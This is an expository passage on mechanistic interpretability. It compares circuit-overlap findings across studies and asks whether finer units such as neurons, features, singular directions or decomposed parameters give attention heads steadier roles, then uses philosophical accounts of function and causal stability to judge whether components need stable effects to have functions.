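Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of about 0.8 between circuits before and after paraphrasing, which seems to contradict the near-zero overlap between groups of templates. (Wu and colleagues cite that work for the claim that paraphrase can change circuits dramatically, but its overlap under paraphrase was higher than under resampling.) The studies compare different things, however:

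| Study | What it compares | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Circuits for single prompts | Signals | Families that differ by model |
| Wu and colleagues | Circuits for single prompts | Edges | Almost no overlap between two groups |
| Rai, Geva and Yao | One circuit per variant | Edges | Median overlap of 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues | Heads active on at least 10% of prompts in a style | Heads | 73% shared |
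| Méloux and colleagues | One circuit per dataset | Edges | Mean overlap of about 0.8 |

Averaging over prompts could by itself produce both a low overlap between prompts and a high overlap between datasets. Suppose that half of the prompts in a task rely on one set of 100 edges and half on another 100, with none in common. The circuits for two prompts from different halves would have an overlap of 0. But a circuit for the whole dataset would contain all 200 edges, and so would a circuit for a paraphrased dataset, as long as paraphrasing left the proportions about the same. These two circuits would have an overlap of 1. Two datasets can therefore have a high overlap even if each involves several mechanisms.

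How distinct the families look also depends on the unit of comparison. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their heads and MLP blocks alone, the families were less distinct than with edges, and much less distinct than with signals. They suggest that different templates may use mostly the same heads, connected in different ways. This would fit well with the heads that Yang and colleagues found in both styles of prompt.

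Noise lowers every overlap between circuits, and it does so more when each circuit comes from a single prompt than when it is averaged over hundreds. Noise can't account for the two groups of templates in GPT-2 small, since circuits within each group overlapped substantially under the same conditions. It could account for much of the difference between prompts in Gemma, where no grouping explains much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the earlier study of sequence copying, also gives a reason not to read too much into edges that differ, because the edges shared by most of its circuits accounted for nearly all of their performance.

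One study could separate these explanations by using the same prompts throughout. It would trace each prompt individually, then average over templates and over the whole dataset, and report overlaps for both heads and edges. Circuits from repeated samples of one template would show how much overlap to expect from a single mechanism. The researchers would also swap activations between prompts from different groups. If the model still answered correctly, the circuits would carry the same information despite differing in their details.

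### The model or the definition

Wu and colleagues see a "profound shortcoming of current models and notions of tasks". They argue that a person can handle every prompt in a task with one algorithm. In the indirect object task, the person would find all the names, remove the duplicates and output what remains. A model that uses different circuits for different templates has stored redundant algorithms. Since they regard intelligence as a form of compression, they conclude that such a model is less intelligent than it could be. They also doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

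The argument about compression is based only on the space needed for this one task. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, and a component that marks the second item in a pair is useful in lists, comparisons and contrasts. Once a model has such components, reusing two of them for indirect objects may take less space than building a dedicated algorithm. The descriptions of GPT-2's signals support this, since they refer to parallel structure and repetition, not to givers or receivers. An unlimited number of templates also doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the 30 templates for subject-verb agreement formed only two groups.

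A task may also seem to lack a single mechanism because of how researchers defined it. "Subject-verb agreement" covers prompts where the relevant noun is the last word and prompts where six more words follow it. The same rule determines the right answer in both cases, but it specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, so many different computations can satisfy it. Some prompts also fit more than one task. Yang and colleagues gave a model the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. They wanted the producer, Dodge, but the model carried out another reasonable task, naming the country, and answered "America". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and prompts with this example activated the heads for naming a country more strongly.

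Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of samples that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one mechanism by definition, and the question would become how many tasks a set of prompts contains for a given model. That number would differ between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M even on identical sentences.

A more serious difficulty is that having "the same circuit" may not divide prompts into groups at all. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for entity binding changed gradually with the position of the box being asked about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, about as high as one could expect for a single mechanism, but those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. On prompts about the eighth position, the first position's circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth position's own circuit.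 If every neighbouring pair belongs to one task, then all eight positions do, including the first and eighth, whose circuits clearly differ. Researchers who wanted to divide the positions into separate tasks would have to choose the boundaries themselves.

A definition based on circuits would still be useful if we could tell which group a new prompt belongs to without tracing it first. Rai, Geva and Yao list how to do this as an open problem. For GPT-2 small, name order is a simple rule for sorting prompts, although it leaves most of the variation between circuits unexplained. It also shows how much of a head's role depends on the task's wording. Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to in both of the representative circuits, but it works by finding the second name in a pair in only one of them.

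## Whether smaller parts have steadier roles

Roles may seem to shift across inputs because researchers have divided networks into the wrong parts. For example, an attention head that continues numbered lists and also completes acronyms may contain two smaller parts that each do one of those jobs consistently. If so, smaller parts should have steadier roles, at least until they are too small to do a whole job. Li and Subramani tested this by comparing circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons.

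### Reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, choosing an object's colour from labelled options, and the easy and hard questions from ARC, a set of school science exams. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000).

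A task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

High reuse therefore supports the membership claim. To find out whether a circuit belongs to one task in particular, they zeroed it and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap of $A$ is

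$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of 0 means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm, on average, as removing the task's own.

They repeated everything with two methods of estimating importance. One was integrated gradients, the refinement of attribution patching that Méloux and colleagues also used. The other was relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal passed back through the layers under modified rules. The table shows the median reuse and the mean gap over models and tasks.

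| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Large units recur across a task's examples but mostly aren't specific to that task, while neurons are task-specific but few of them recur. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

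Both methods show this contrast, but they often select different units for a circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Some of the neurons' apparent inconsistency could therefore come from error in the scores.

The pattern does not hold for every task. Some heads and MLP blocks appeared in the circuit for every addition example but not in every circuit for another task. Removing them reduced the models' accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task, so those neurons were neither specific to the task nor necessary for it.

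### Why large units look constant

The high reuse in Gemma 2 2B is almost entirely due to the size of the circuits. Each example's circuit has about 24 units, and under integrated gradients nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22, an overlap of 0.85, even if the examples have nothing in common. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably also ruin any task, which by itself would bring the specificity gap close to 0.

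In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 units: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. Another, head 15.18, put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition prompts, 47% on the truth values in Boolean prompts and 47% on the names in indirect object prompts. Head 15.18 may follow a single rule, such as "attend to the items in question". If so, its operation is fixed even though it isn't specific to any task.

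A large unit can also look steady just because it adds up many unsteady ones. Suppose that a block's effect is the sum of the effects of $n$ neurons, which vary independently and all have the same mean and the same coefficient of variation $\mathrm{CV}$. Then

$$\mathrm{CV}_{\text{block}} = \frac{\mathrm{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 neurons and a coefficient of 3 for each, the block's coefficient is 0.3. A whole network treated as one unit would have a reuse of 100% and a specificity gap of 0. Researchers can always get steadier roles by choosing bigger units, so steadiness can't be the test of whether they have found the right ones.

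### Why small units look inconstant

A neuron that appears in 40% of the circuits for a task's examples adds nothing to reuse, because that is too few for it to be included in the task's circuit. If every neuron in every circuit were like this, reuse would be 0, although each neuron would appear four times as often as it would if each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons. A reuse of 3.9% therefore doesn't mean that the other 96% of an example's neurons appear in no other example's circuit.

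A steady mechanism could produce low reuse in two ways. First, the neurons may be interchangeable. If ten neurons write nearly the same thing, and slight differences in the input determine which three are included in the circuit, each appears in 30% of the circuits on average, even though the group does the same job every time. Removing any one of them should then do little harm on any input. Second, each neuron may serve only a few inputs, such as sentences in which the answer is "Mary". In that case, it should be possible to predict from the input which neuron matters, and removing that neuron should hurt performance on those inputs.

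Li and Subramani's preliminary results on features suggest that specialisation is at least part of the explanation. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the increase over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons, and the circuits needed only a tenth as many features as neurons. A dictionary with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks they tried.

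On the indirect object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that identify the name differ from example to example. This makes sense if features stand for particular names, since a "Mary" feature wouldn't help in a sentence about Alice and Bob. However, the second test removed over a thousand features per example, far more than the first, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

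Features may not be a better unit than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons performed as well as circuits made of the same number of features.

### Directions inside a head

Heads can also be split along directions in their weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

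$$W x = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k\, (v_k^\top x)$$

Part $k$ multiplies the component of the input $x$ along the direction $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_k$. The researchers gave each part a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to keep the model's output the same while minimizing their sum. On three tasks, including indirect object identification, a small share of the parts closely reproduced the model's behaviour. Several parts of the same name mover head mattered, which the researchers took to be overlapping subfunctions, although they couldn't fully interpret some of the directions.

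Each of these parts can write along only one line, so its operation is fixed by construction, but its effect can still reverse. On a task about gendered pronouns, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found directions that consistently shift the prediction towards "he" or "she", with a strength that depends on the context. However, if a part raises the logit of "she" relative to "he" when $v_k^\top x$ is 2, it lowers it when $v_k^\top x$ is −2.

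It also isn't clear that these directions are the network's own divisions, because the decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, even a random one. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that several features can line up with these directions only if the features are nearly perpendicular. Otherwise, a single direction may mix several features. The paper proves that alignment occurs under certain conditions, and its tests on GPT-2 and Pythia confirm predictions that follow from alignment. Finer units also don't necessarily make prompts look more alike. The prompt families that Franco and colleagues found were most distinct when they described circuits by directions inside heads.

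### Models with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained models in which the great majority of weights are zero, instead of looking for better parts in an ordinary model. In these models, the circuits for specific tasks were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. Replacing every neuron outside a circuit with its average activation preserved performance on the task, while deleting the few neurons inside the circuit severely harmed performance.

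Circuits might shrink because the model has merged its separate mechanisms for different templates into one. Wu and colleagues tested this in the same models with two Python tasks, one about single and double quotation marks and the other about "else" and "elif". As the number of nonzero weights fell, the overlap between circuits for different templates rose substantially, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose comparably. A single mechanism for quotation marks would explain why the circuits for that task's templates overlapped more with each other, but not why they also overlapped more with the circuits for "else" and "elif".

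The alternative that Wu and colleagues suggest is that each part takes on more jobs in a sparse model. They leave the question open, and report that even the sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Chance could also contribute. If two circuits each contain $m$ edges drawn at random from $N$ usable ones, their overlap is about

$$J \approx \frac{m}{2N - m}$$

Two random circuits of 1,000 edges have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.05 when there are 10,000 usable edges and 0.33 when there are 2,000. If sparse training leaves fewer usable edges, the overlap between templates and the overlap between tasks would both rise without any merging. A better test would be to swap activations between templates and between tasks, and check whether the model still gives the right answer only when the swap is between templates.

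### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's parts in its weights, without assuming that they are heads or neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea of writing all of a network's weights as a sum of components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible in use on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute this takes by splitting each weight matrix into pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction, and by training a second network to predict which pieces can be removed on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to a toy model with induction heads and to GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to the whole of a small language model with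 four layers and 67 million parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues require that each input needs few components and that one can remove the rest in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. During training, they search for the most damaging combinations they can find. One could meet the first requirement by inventing a separate component for every training input, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input, and declaring all the others unnecessary there. These components would form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. The lookup table fails the second requirement because leaving in the components for other inputs would spoil the output.

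The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each token position. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In transcoders, which approximate MLP layers with a dictionary of features, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network's own structure and not just how many pieces the researchers made available.

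In one case, a nearly constant role belongs to a pair of pieces that no single head contains, which also supports the idea that heads are the wrong unit. One head in the model's second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but the two pieces produce attention to recent tokens in several of that layer's heads at once. The model needs these pieces at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, and removing one of them greatly reduced this attention.

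The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the necessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A longer search found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The 2.1% figure also isn't independent evidence that a network's parts have narrow roles, because the method trains for narrow roles.

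Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that even these pieces can have more than one role. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. They penalized frequently needed pieces to encourage such pieces to split. They aren't confident that this is the best way to define a simple piece, and they say that the field has no general measure of simplicity. Without one, it is hard to refute the claim that roles would be steady if networks were decomposed properly, because anyone can blame an unsteady role on a poor decomposition.

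### Parts that are silent on most inputs

A part that matters on few inputs gets a high coefficient of variation even if it is perfectly regular. Suppose its effect is always the same on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For $p = 0.02$, the coefficient is 7, far above the 0.5 typical of edges in GPT-2 small. It would be 0 if measured only on the inputs where the part has an effect.

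Whether a part that is inactive on some inputs has a fixed role or a conditional one depends on why it is inactive. A part that writes $u\,(v^\top x)$ writes nothing when the input has no component along $v$. The same rule determines when it is active and when it is inactive, so it has one fixed operation that includes the condition. However, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a part can respond strongly and still be unnecessary because later parts suppress its effect. Its role then depends on the rest of the network, and its own rule is not enough to predict when it will matter.

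A stated condition also has to hold on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this for single weights in MLP layers:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, for what those places have in common.
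3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure what share of the added loss disappears (the recovery).
4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply, and measure the same share (the inverse).

A rule passes if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of all positions. For example, if zeroing a weight adds 0.010 to the loss and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves 0.009, the inverse is 0.1, so the rule meets both thresholds. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on the text used to write the rule, on one new sample of text, and reliably across ten further samples.

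| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On one new sample, the pass rate fell by about a third in the ordinary story model and by more than half in Pythia. Under the stricter test across ten samples, hardly any weights in the ordinary models still had a passing rule. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a rule that passed. The others may have no short condition, or the language model may have failed to find it.

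A rule can pass the test by predicting when a weight matters, without predicting what the weight does. One weight in the story model matters mostly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". The rule for this weight would still pass if the weight raised the logit of a name after some of these words and the logit of a comma after others. Showing that the weight has a single role around these words would also require predicting which logits it raises or lowers in new sentences about people speaking.

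## Whether a part needs a stable effect to have a function

When researchers call an attention head a name mover, they are giving it a function. They mean that it contributes something to the model, and not only that the output changed when they removed it. The variation in measured effects gives a sceptic an argument against such labels:

1. A component has a function only if it makes a stable causal contribution to the model's behaviour.
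2. Components' measured contributions vary widely from input to input.
3. Therefore components have no functions, only effects on particular inputs.

Méloux and colleagues come close to the second premise when they call a component's effect volatile, but they don't draw the sceptic's conclusion. The premise is largely true if "contribution" means the effect on the output. The effects of single edges in GPT-2 small often vary between inputs by about half their mean, and heads 9.3 and 13.5 in Gemma push in opposite directions after two kinds of false statement. Researchers' choices of measurement explain some of this variation, but probably not all.

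The premise is much less secure if "contribution" means the operation the component performs. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small improves the model's predictions on some inputs and worsens them on others, but one rule, copy suppression, explains most of what it does in both cases. The sceptic therefore needs the first premise to hold for effects, and it isn't obvious why a function should require a stable effect. Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about what a function requires.

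### Functions as contributions to a capacity

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that a part's function is to enable something the system can't do without that part. Plants can't photosynthesise without chlorophyll, so the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis. Anyone who ablates a head and infers its function from the damage relies on much the same idea. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, even though his right kidney could do this alone. Removing the left kidney would have little effect if the right one worked and a large effect if the right one failed. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are similar, because ablating them makes other heads start copying the name.

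Cummins proposed that scientists mention functions in order to explain how a system is able to do something. They break a complicated capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts and show how the parts' organisation produces the whole. His definition has five variables. Part $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to $\psi$, if

- $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$, and
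- $A$ adequately explains the capacity of $s$ to $\psi$, partly by appeal to the capacity of $x$ to $\phi$.

For a name mover, $x$ is head 9.9, $\phi$-ing is copying the name it attends to, $s$ is GPT-2 small, and $\psi$-ing is completing sentences with the indirect object. The analysis $A$ is Wang and colleagues' account, in which earlier heads detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it.

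The definition requires a capacity, and doesn't specify how large an effect must be or how often it must occur. Cummins treats a capacity as a disposition, like solubility in water. A sugar cube in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Only the link between trigger and response has to be regular. If head 9.9 would copy any name it attended to, it has that capacity on every input, including those where it attends to something else or where later layers cancel what it writes.

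A part can also have several functions. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line that makes more than one product, where a worker's skill may be irrelevant to the first product and still be that worker's function relative to the second. On this account, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B would have two functions, continuing series and helping to complete acronyms, whereas the sceptic concluded that such a head has none.

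A part's function doesn't have to be useful to exercise, either. Cummins imagines pigeons for which flying no longer helps the species survive, and argues that enabling flight would still be a function of their wings. By the same reasoning, head 10.7 can have the function of suppressing copied words even in sentences where the copied word is the right answer. The head has this function relative to an analysis of how the model avoids repeating itself, and it contributes nothing to the model's capacity to name the indirect object.

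One objection is that this account assigns functions too easily. Every part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and the heartbeat explains why the combined noise throbs, so the heart would seem to have the function of making the body throb audibly. Cummins replies that an analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation is more complex. The heart-noise analysis falls short on all three criteria, since it explains a noise as a combination of noises. He accepts that this makes the appropriateness of functional language a matter of degree.

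A ranking of heads by average effect also does badly on this scale. It attributes part of the logit difference to each head, so the parts' contributions are of the same kind as the total and their organisation is little more than addition. In Wang and colleagues' account, however, no head has the capacity to find the indirect object. The model finds it through the order in which heads with simpler capacities act. This analysis would support assigning functions to the heads even if every head's effect varied tenfold between sentences.

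### Functions from selection, and whether training supplies them

Cummins's definition has trouble with malfunction. A heart that can no longer pump lacks the capacity to pump, so by this definition pumping isn't its function, although a doctor would say it is failing to do what it is for. Accounts based on history handle this case better. On these accounts, a part's function is roughly whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led selection to favour them. Millikan (2021) calls these "proper functions" and contrasts them with "Cummins functions".

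This account doesn't require a steady effect either. Hardly any sperm cells fertilise an egg, but selection still favoured them for fertilisation. A function can therefore depend on an effect that occurs once in many millions of cases, as long as that effect explains why the part exists.

Whether a head can have a function of this kind depends on whether training counts as selection. Cummins doubted that even natural selection explains why an organism has a given part. In his account, mutation alters an organism's genetic plan regardless of what the new structure will do. Selection can then "trim the set" of plans by removing those that do badly, but it can't change any of them. His example is the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Marine species have the opposite problem but also have the vacuole, almost certainly for the same reason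 as the freshwater species. What the vacuole does in each species therefore can't be why it is there.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a reply to Cummins, accepts that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now. But it objects that Cummins goes too far when he rules out history altogether. A function doesn't have to explain a part's origin, but that doesn't mean it never can.

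Training avoids Cummins's objection to natural selection, because it changes the plan itself. At each step, the basic form of gradient descent changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial w}$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the loss on text $x_i$, $n$ is the number of texts in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each weight moves in a particular direction because moving that way would improve the predictions. The past effects of a head's weights are therefore among the causes of its present weights, and this is a more direct link than the one Cummins allowed between a vacuole's work and its presence.

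The formula averages over texts, so training can strengthen a part that does harm on most of them. Suppose that slightly strengthening a head lowers the loss by 10 units on 30 of 100 texts and raises it by 1 unit on the other 70. The average loss falls by (300 − 70)/100 = 2.3 units, so training strengthens the head. If training confers functions, it can therefore confer them on parts whose effects often reverse. Copy suppression is a plausible example, because head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the average loss on web text, the kind of text the model learned from, even though it sometimes makes the right answer less likely.

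The comparison with evolution is imperfect. A heart exists because organisms copied earlier hearts, while an attention head develops through changes to the same head during training. Training can also leave a network with parts that it never favoured for what they now do. Biologists call a by-product of selection a spandrel and a trait with a new use an exaptation, and Millikan treats exaptations and useful spandrels as varieties of Cummins functions. The second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues studied resemble exaptations. They kept copying the label that the first layer pointed to, but a change in the first layer made this copying part of a new strategy.

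A claim about selected function is therefore harder to establish than a claim about capacity. Researchers would have to save copies of the model during training, measure how the head affected the loss in each copy, and show that this effect explains how the head's weights changed. Ablating the head in the finished model can't show this, even if the effect is stable across inputs.

### Stability comes in degrees

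Under the first premise, a contribution is either stable or not, but Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, treats stability as a matter of degree. A causal relation is insensitive, or stable, to the extent that it would still hold if the background conditions were different. If Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock at it, the same throw would still have broken it a minute later, a few feet to the left or on a colder day. Suzy could also break the bottle by scratching her nose, if Billy had promised to throw a rock when she did. Philosophers usually count both dependences as causal, but the second holds only in very special circumstances.

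Perfect stability is too strict a requirement. Woodward points out that even the second law of thermodynamics has exceptions, although it is extremely stable for systems with many molecules. If the first premise requires perfect stability, it also rules out functions for hearts and kidneys. If it requires less, the sceptic has to say how much stability a function needs, and the argument will then apply only to some components.

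How stable a relation is also depends on which changes count. Economists don't mind that a generalisation about buyers would fail if a surgeon altered the buyers' brains, but they would mind if it failed when relative costs changed. Similarly, a claim about how a head handles English sentences may still be acceptable if the head does something else in Python code. It would be a more serious problem if the claim failed whenever the two names in the sentence changed places. People may disagree about which changes matter, so Woodward proposes stating the set of background conditions and asking whether the relation holds in all, most or few of them.

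He also describes a way of making a sensitive relation easier to understand, which is to divide it into links that are each less sensitive. The path from Suzy's nose to the broken bottle runs through a promise and a throw. People keep promises in many circumstances, and rocks break bottles in many circumstances, so each link is fairly stable even though the whole chain isn't. The path from a head to the logit difference divides in a similar way:

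- from what the head reads to what it writes
- from what it writes to what later layers do with it
- from there to the logits

An ablation experiment measures only the effect over the whole path, which can vary widely even when the first link is almost perfectly stable.

Ablation has another limitation as evidence of instability. Woodward distinguishes two questions about a cause: whether the effect would still follow if the cause were present in other circumstances, and whether the effect would fail to occur if the cause were absent. He argues that people care mainly about the first. Ablation tests the second, and its results vary a great deal because the output survives the loss of a head whenever a backup head takes over. Denoising, which inserts a component's activation into a run on another input, comes closer to testing the first. Woodward initially leaves out cases with backups and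 suggests handling them by holding the other causes fixed, which in a transformer would mean freezing the backup heads during the ablation.

There are two ways to replace an unstable causal claim with a more stable one. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) illustrates the first with an imaginary gene. "This gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it, while "this gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth, because it holds in those circumstances and many others. The second way is to specify the circumstances in which the original claim holds. For example, cholesterol causes heart disease only if it is low-density. Saying so doesn't add any circumstances in which the claim holds, but it tells people which circumstances those are, which the paper calls guidance.

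Both repairs have counterparts in interpretability. "Head 10.7 lowers the logit of 'love'" can be broadened to "head 10.7 lowers the logit of any word that the model predicts and that has already occurred", which makes predictions about text that nobody has tested yet. With guidance about when it applies, "head 9.3 favours memory over the prompt" becomes "head 9.3 favours memory over the prompt after one false sentence". This version mostly records where the original claim held, and its value depends on whether "one false sentence" is the condition that matters.

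### Every context or a fair sample

"This head promotes the right name" is a general claim about many inputs, like "smoking causes heart disease". Philosophers disagree about how many exceptions such a claim can have. Cartwright (1979) argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every group of situations that are alike in all other causally relevant respects.

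Her main reason was that averages can mislead when causes occur together. Suppose that among people who exercise, 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get heart disease, and that among people who don't, the rates are 40% and 30%. Smoking is harmful in both groups. But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, the overall rates are 13% for smokers and 27.5% for non-smokers, so smoking looks protective. To see the harm, one has to compare smokers and non-smokers who exercise the same amount.

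Patching experiments avoid this problem. A researcher runs the same sentence with the head intact and with its output replaced, so no other feature of the sentence can differ between the two runs. $\bar{E}_c$ is therefore an average of fair comparisons, and Cartwright's reason for distrusting averages over mixed populations doesn't apply to it. Only her demand that the effect have the same direction everywhere remains.

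Cartwright defends that demand with a case in which two causes interact. Swallowing an acid poison can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali poison, but swallowing both may do no harm. Her solution is to claim only that acid without alkali causes death, and that alkali without acid does too. Since people could rescue any claim by adding conditions, she requires the added condition to be a causal factor that itself passes the test. A researcher who says that a head promotes the right name "except on these twelve sentences" hasn't met this requirement.

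Ellery Eells, who also defended the every-context standard, added that causal claims are relative to a population. If a factor raises the probability of an effect in some contexts and lowers it in others, Eells calls it mixed for that population, meaning it is neither a positive nor a negative cause. Hitchcock (1993) notes that Eells intended this as a theory of generalisations and had a separate theory of single cases, such as whether smoking gave Harry cancer. A head's effect on one input is a single case, so the head can clearly have promoted the right name on one sentence even if it is mixed over the dataset.

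Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, restating an argument from 1984, asks what would happen if smoking made lung cancer twelve times as likely on average but a few people had a constitution that reversed the effect. By the every-context standard, "smoking causes lung cancer" would be false. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have reason to believe it either, which would be convenient for the tobacco industry. Dupré proposes that a cause needs to raise the probability of its effect only in a fair sample, meaning one in which other relevant factors are as common as in the whole population. For single-input effects, with contexts $B$ that each make up a share $P(B)$ of the inputs, this test becomes

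$$\sum_B P(B)\, \bar{E}_B > 0$$

where $\bar{E}_B$ is the average effect in context $B$.

To compare the standards, suppose that a head has these effects on the logit difference in ten sentences that fairly represent a larger dataset:

| Sentences | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first (60%) | +2, +1, +3, +2, +1, +3 | +2 |
| Subject first (40%) | −1, +1, −2, −2 | −1 |

By Dupré's standard, the head promotes the right name, because its average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. By the every-context standard, the head is mixed for the dataset, since three of the ten effects are negative. It is a positive cause among the sentences with the indirect object first. Among the other four sentences it is still mixed, because one effect is +1 and the other three are negative, so name order alone doesn't determine whether the effect is positive.

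Dupré's verdict depends on the mixture of sentences. If 80% of them put the subject first, the average would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the head would count as opposing the right name even though the model hadn't changed. Eells objected with a similar case, in which smoking harms people who don't exercise and protects people who do. Dupré accepted the result, since the effect of smoking on a population already depends on people's biochemistry and he saw no reason it shouldn't also depend on their habits.

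Two heads can have the same average effect but differ on Woodward's measure. This head's effect is positive on 70% of the sentences. A second head with an effect of +0.8 on all ten sentences would have the same average and a positive effect on 100%. Blanchard and colleagues likewise point out that measures of causal strength are averages and can be equal for two relations that differ in stability. They cite evidence that people prefer explanations that use the more stable relation.

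Dupré also asks why the every-context standard requires a cause's effect to have the same direction in every context but not the same strength. A factor that reverses a cause's effect isn't so different from one that reduces it to almost nothing, so a consistent defender of the standard should require uniform strength as well. The head in the table would then have no general effect even among the sentences with the indirect object first, because its effects there range from +1 to +3. The requirement of uniform strength is close to the sceptic's first premise, but Dupré meant it to show how implausible the standard becomes when applied consistently.

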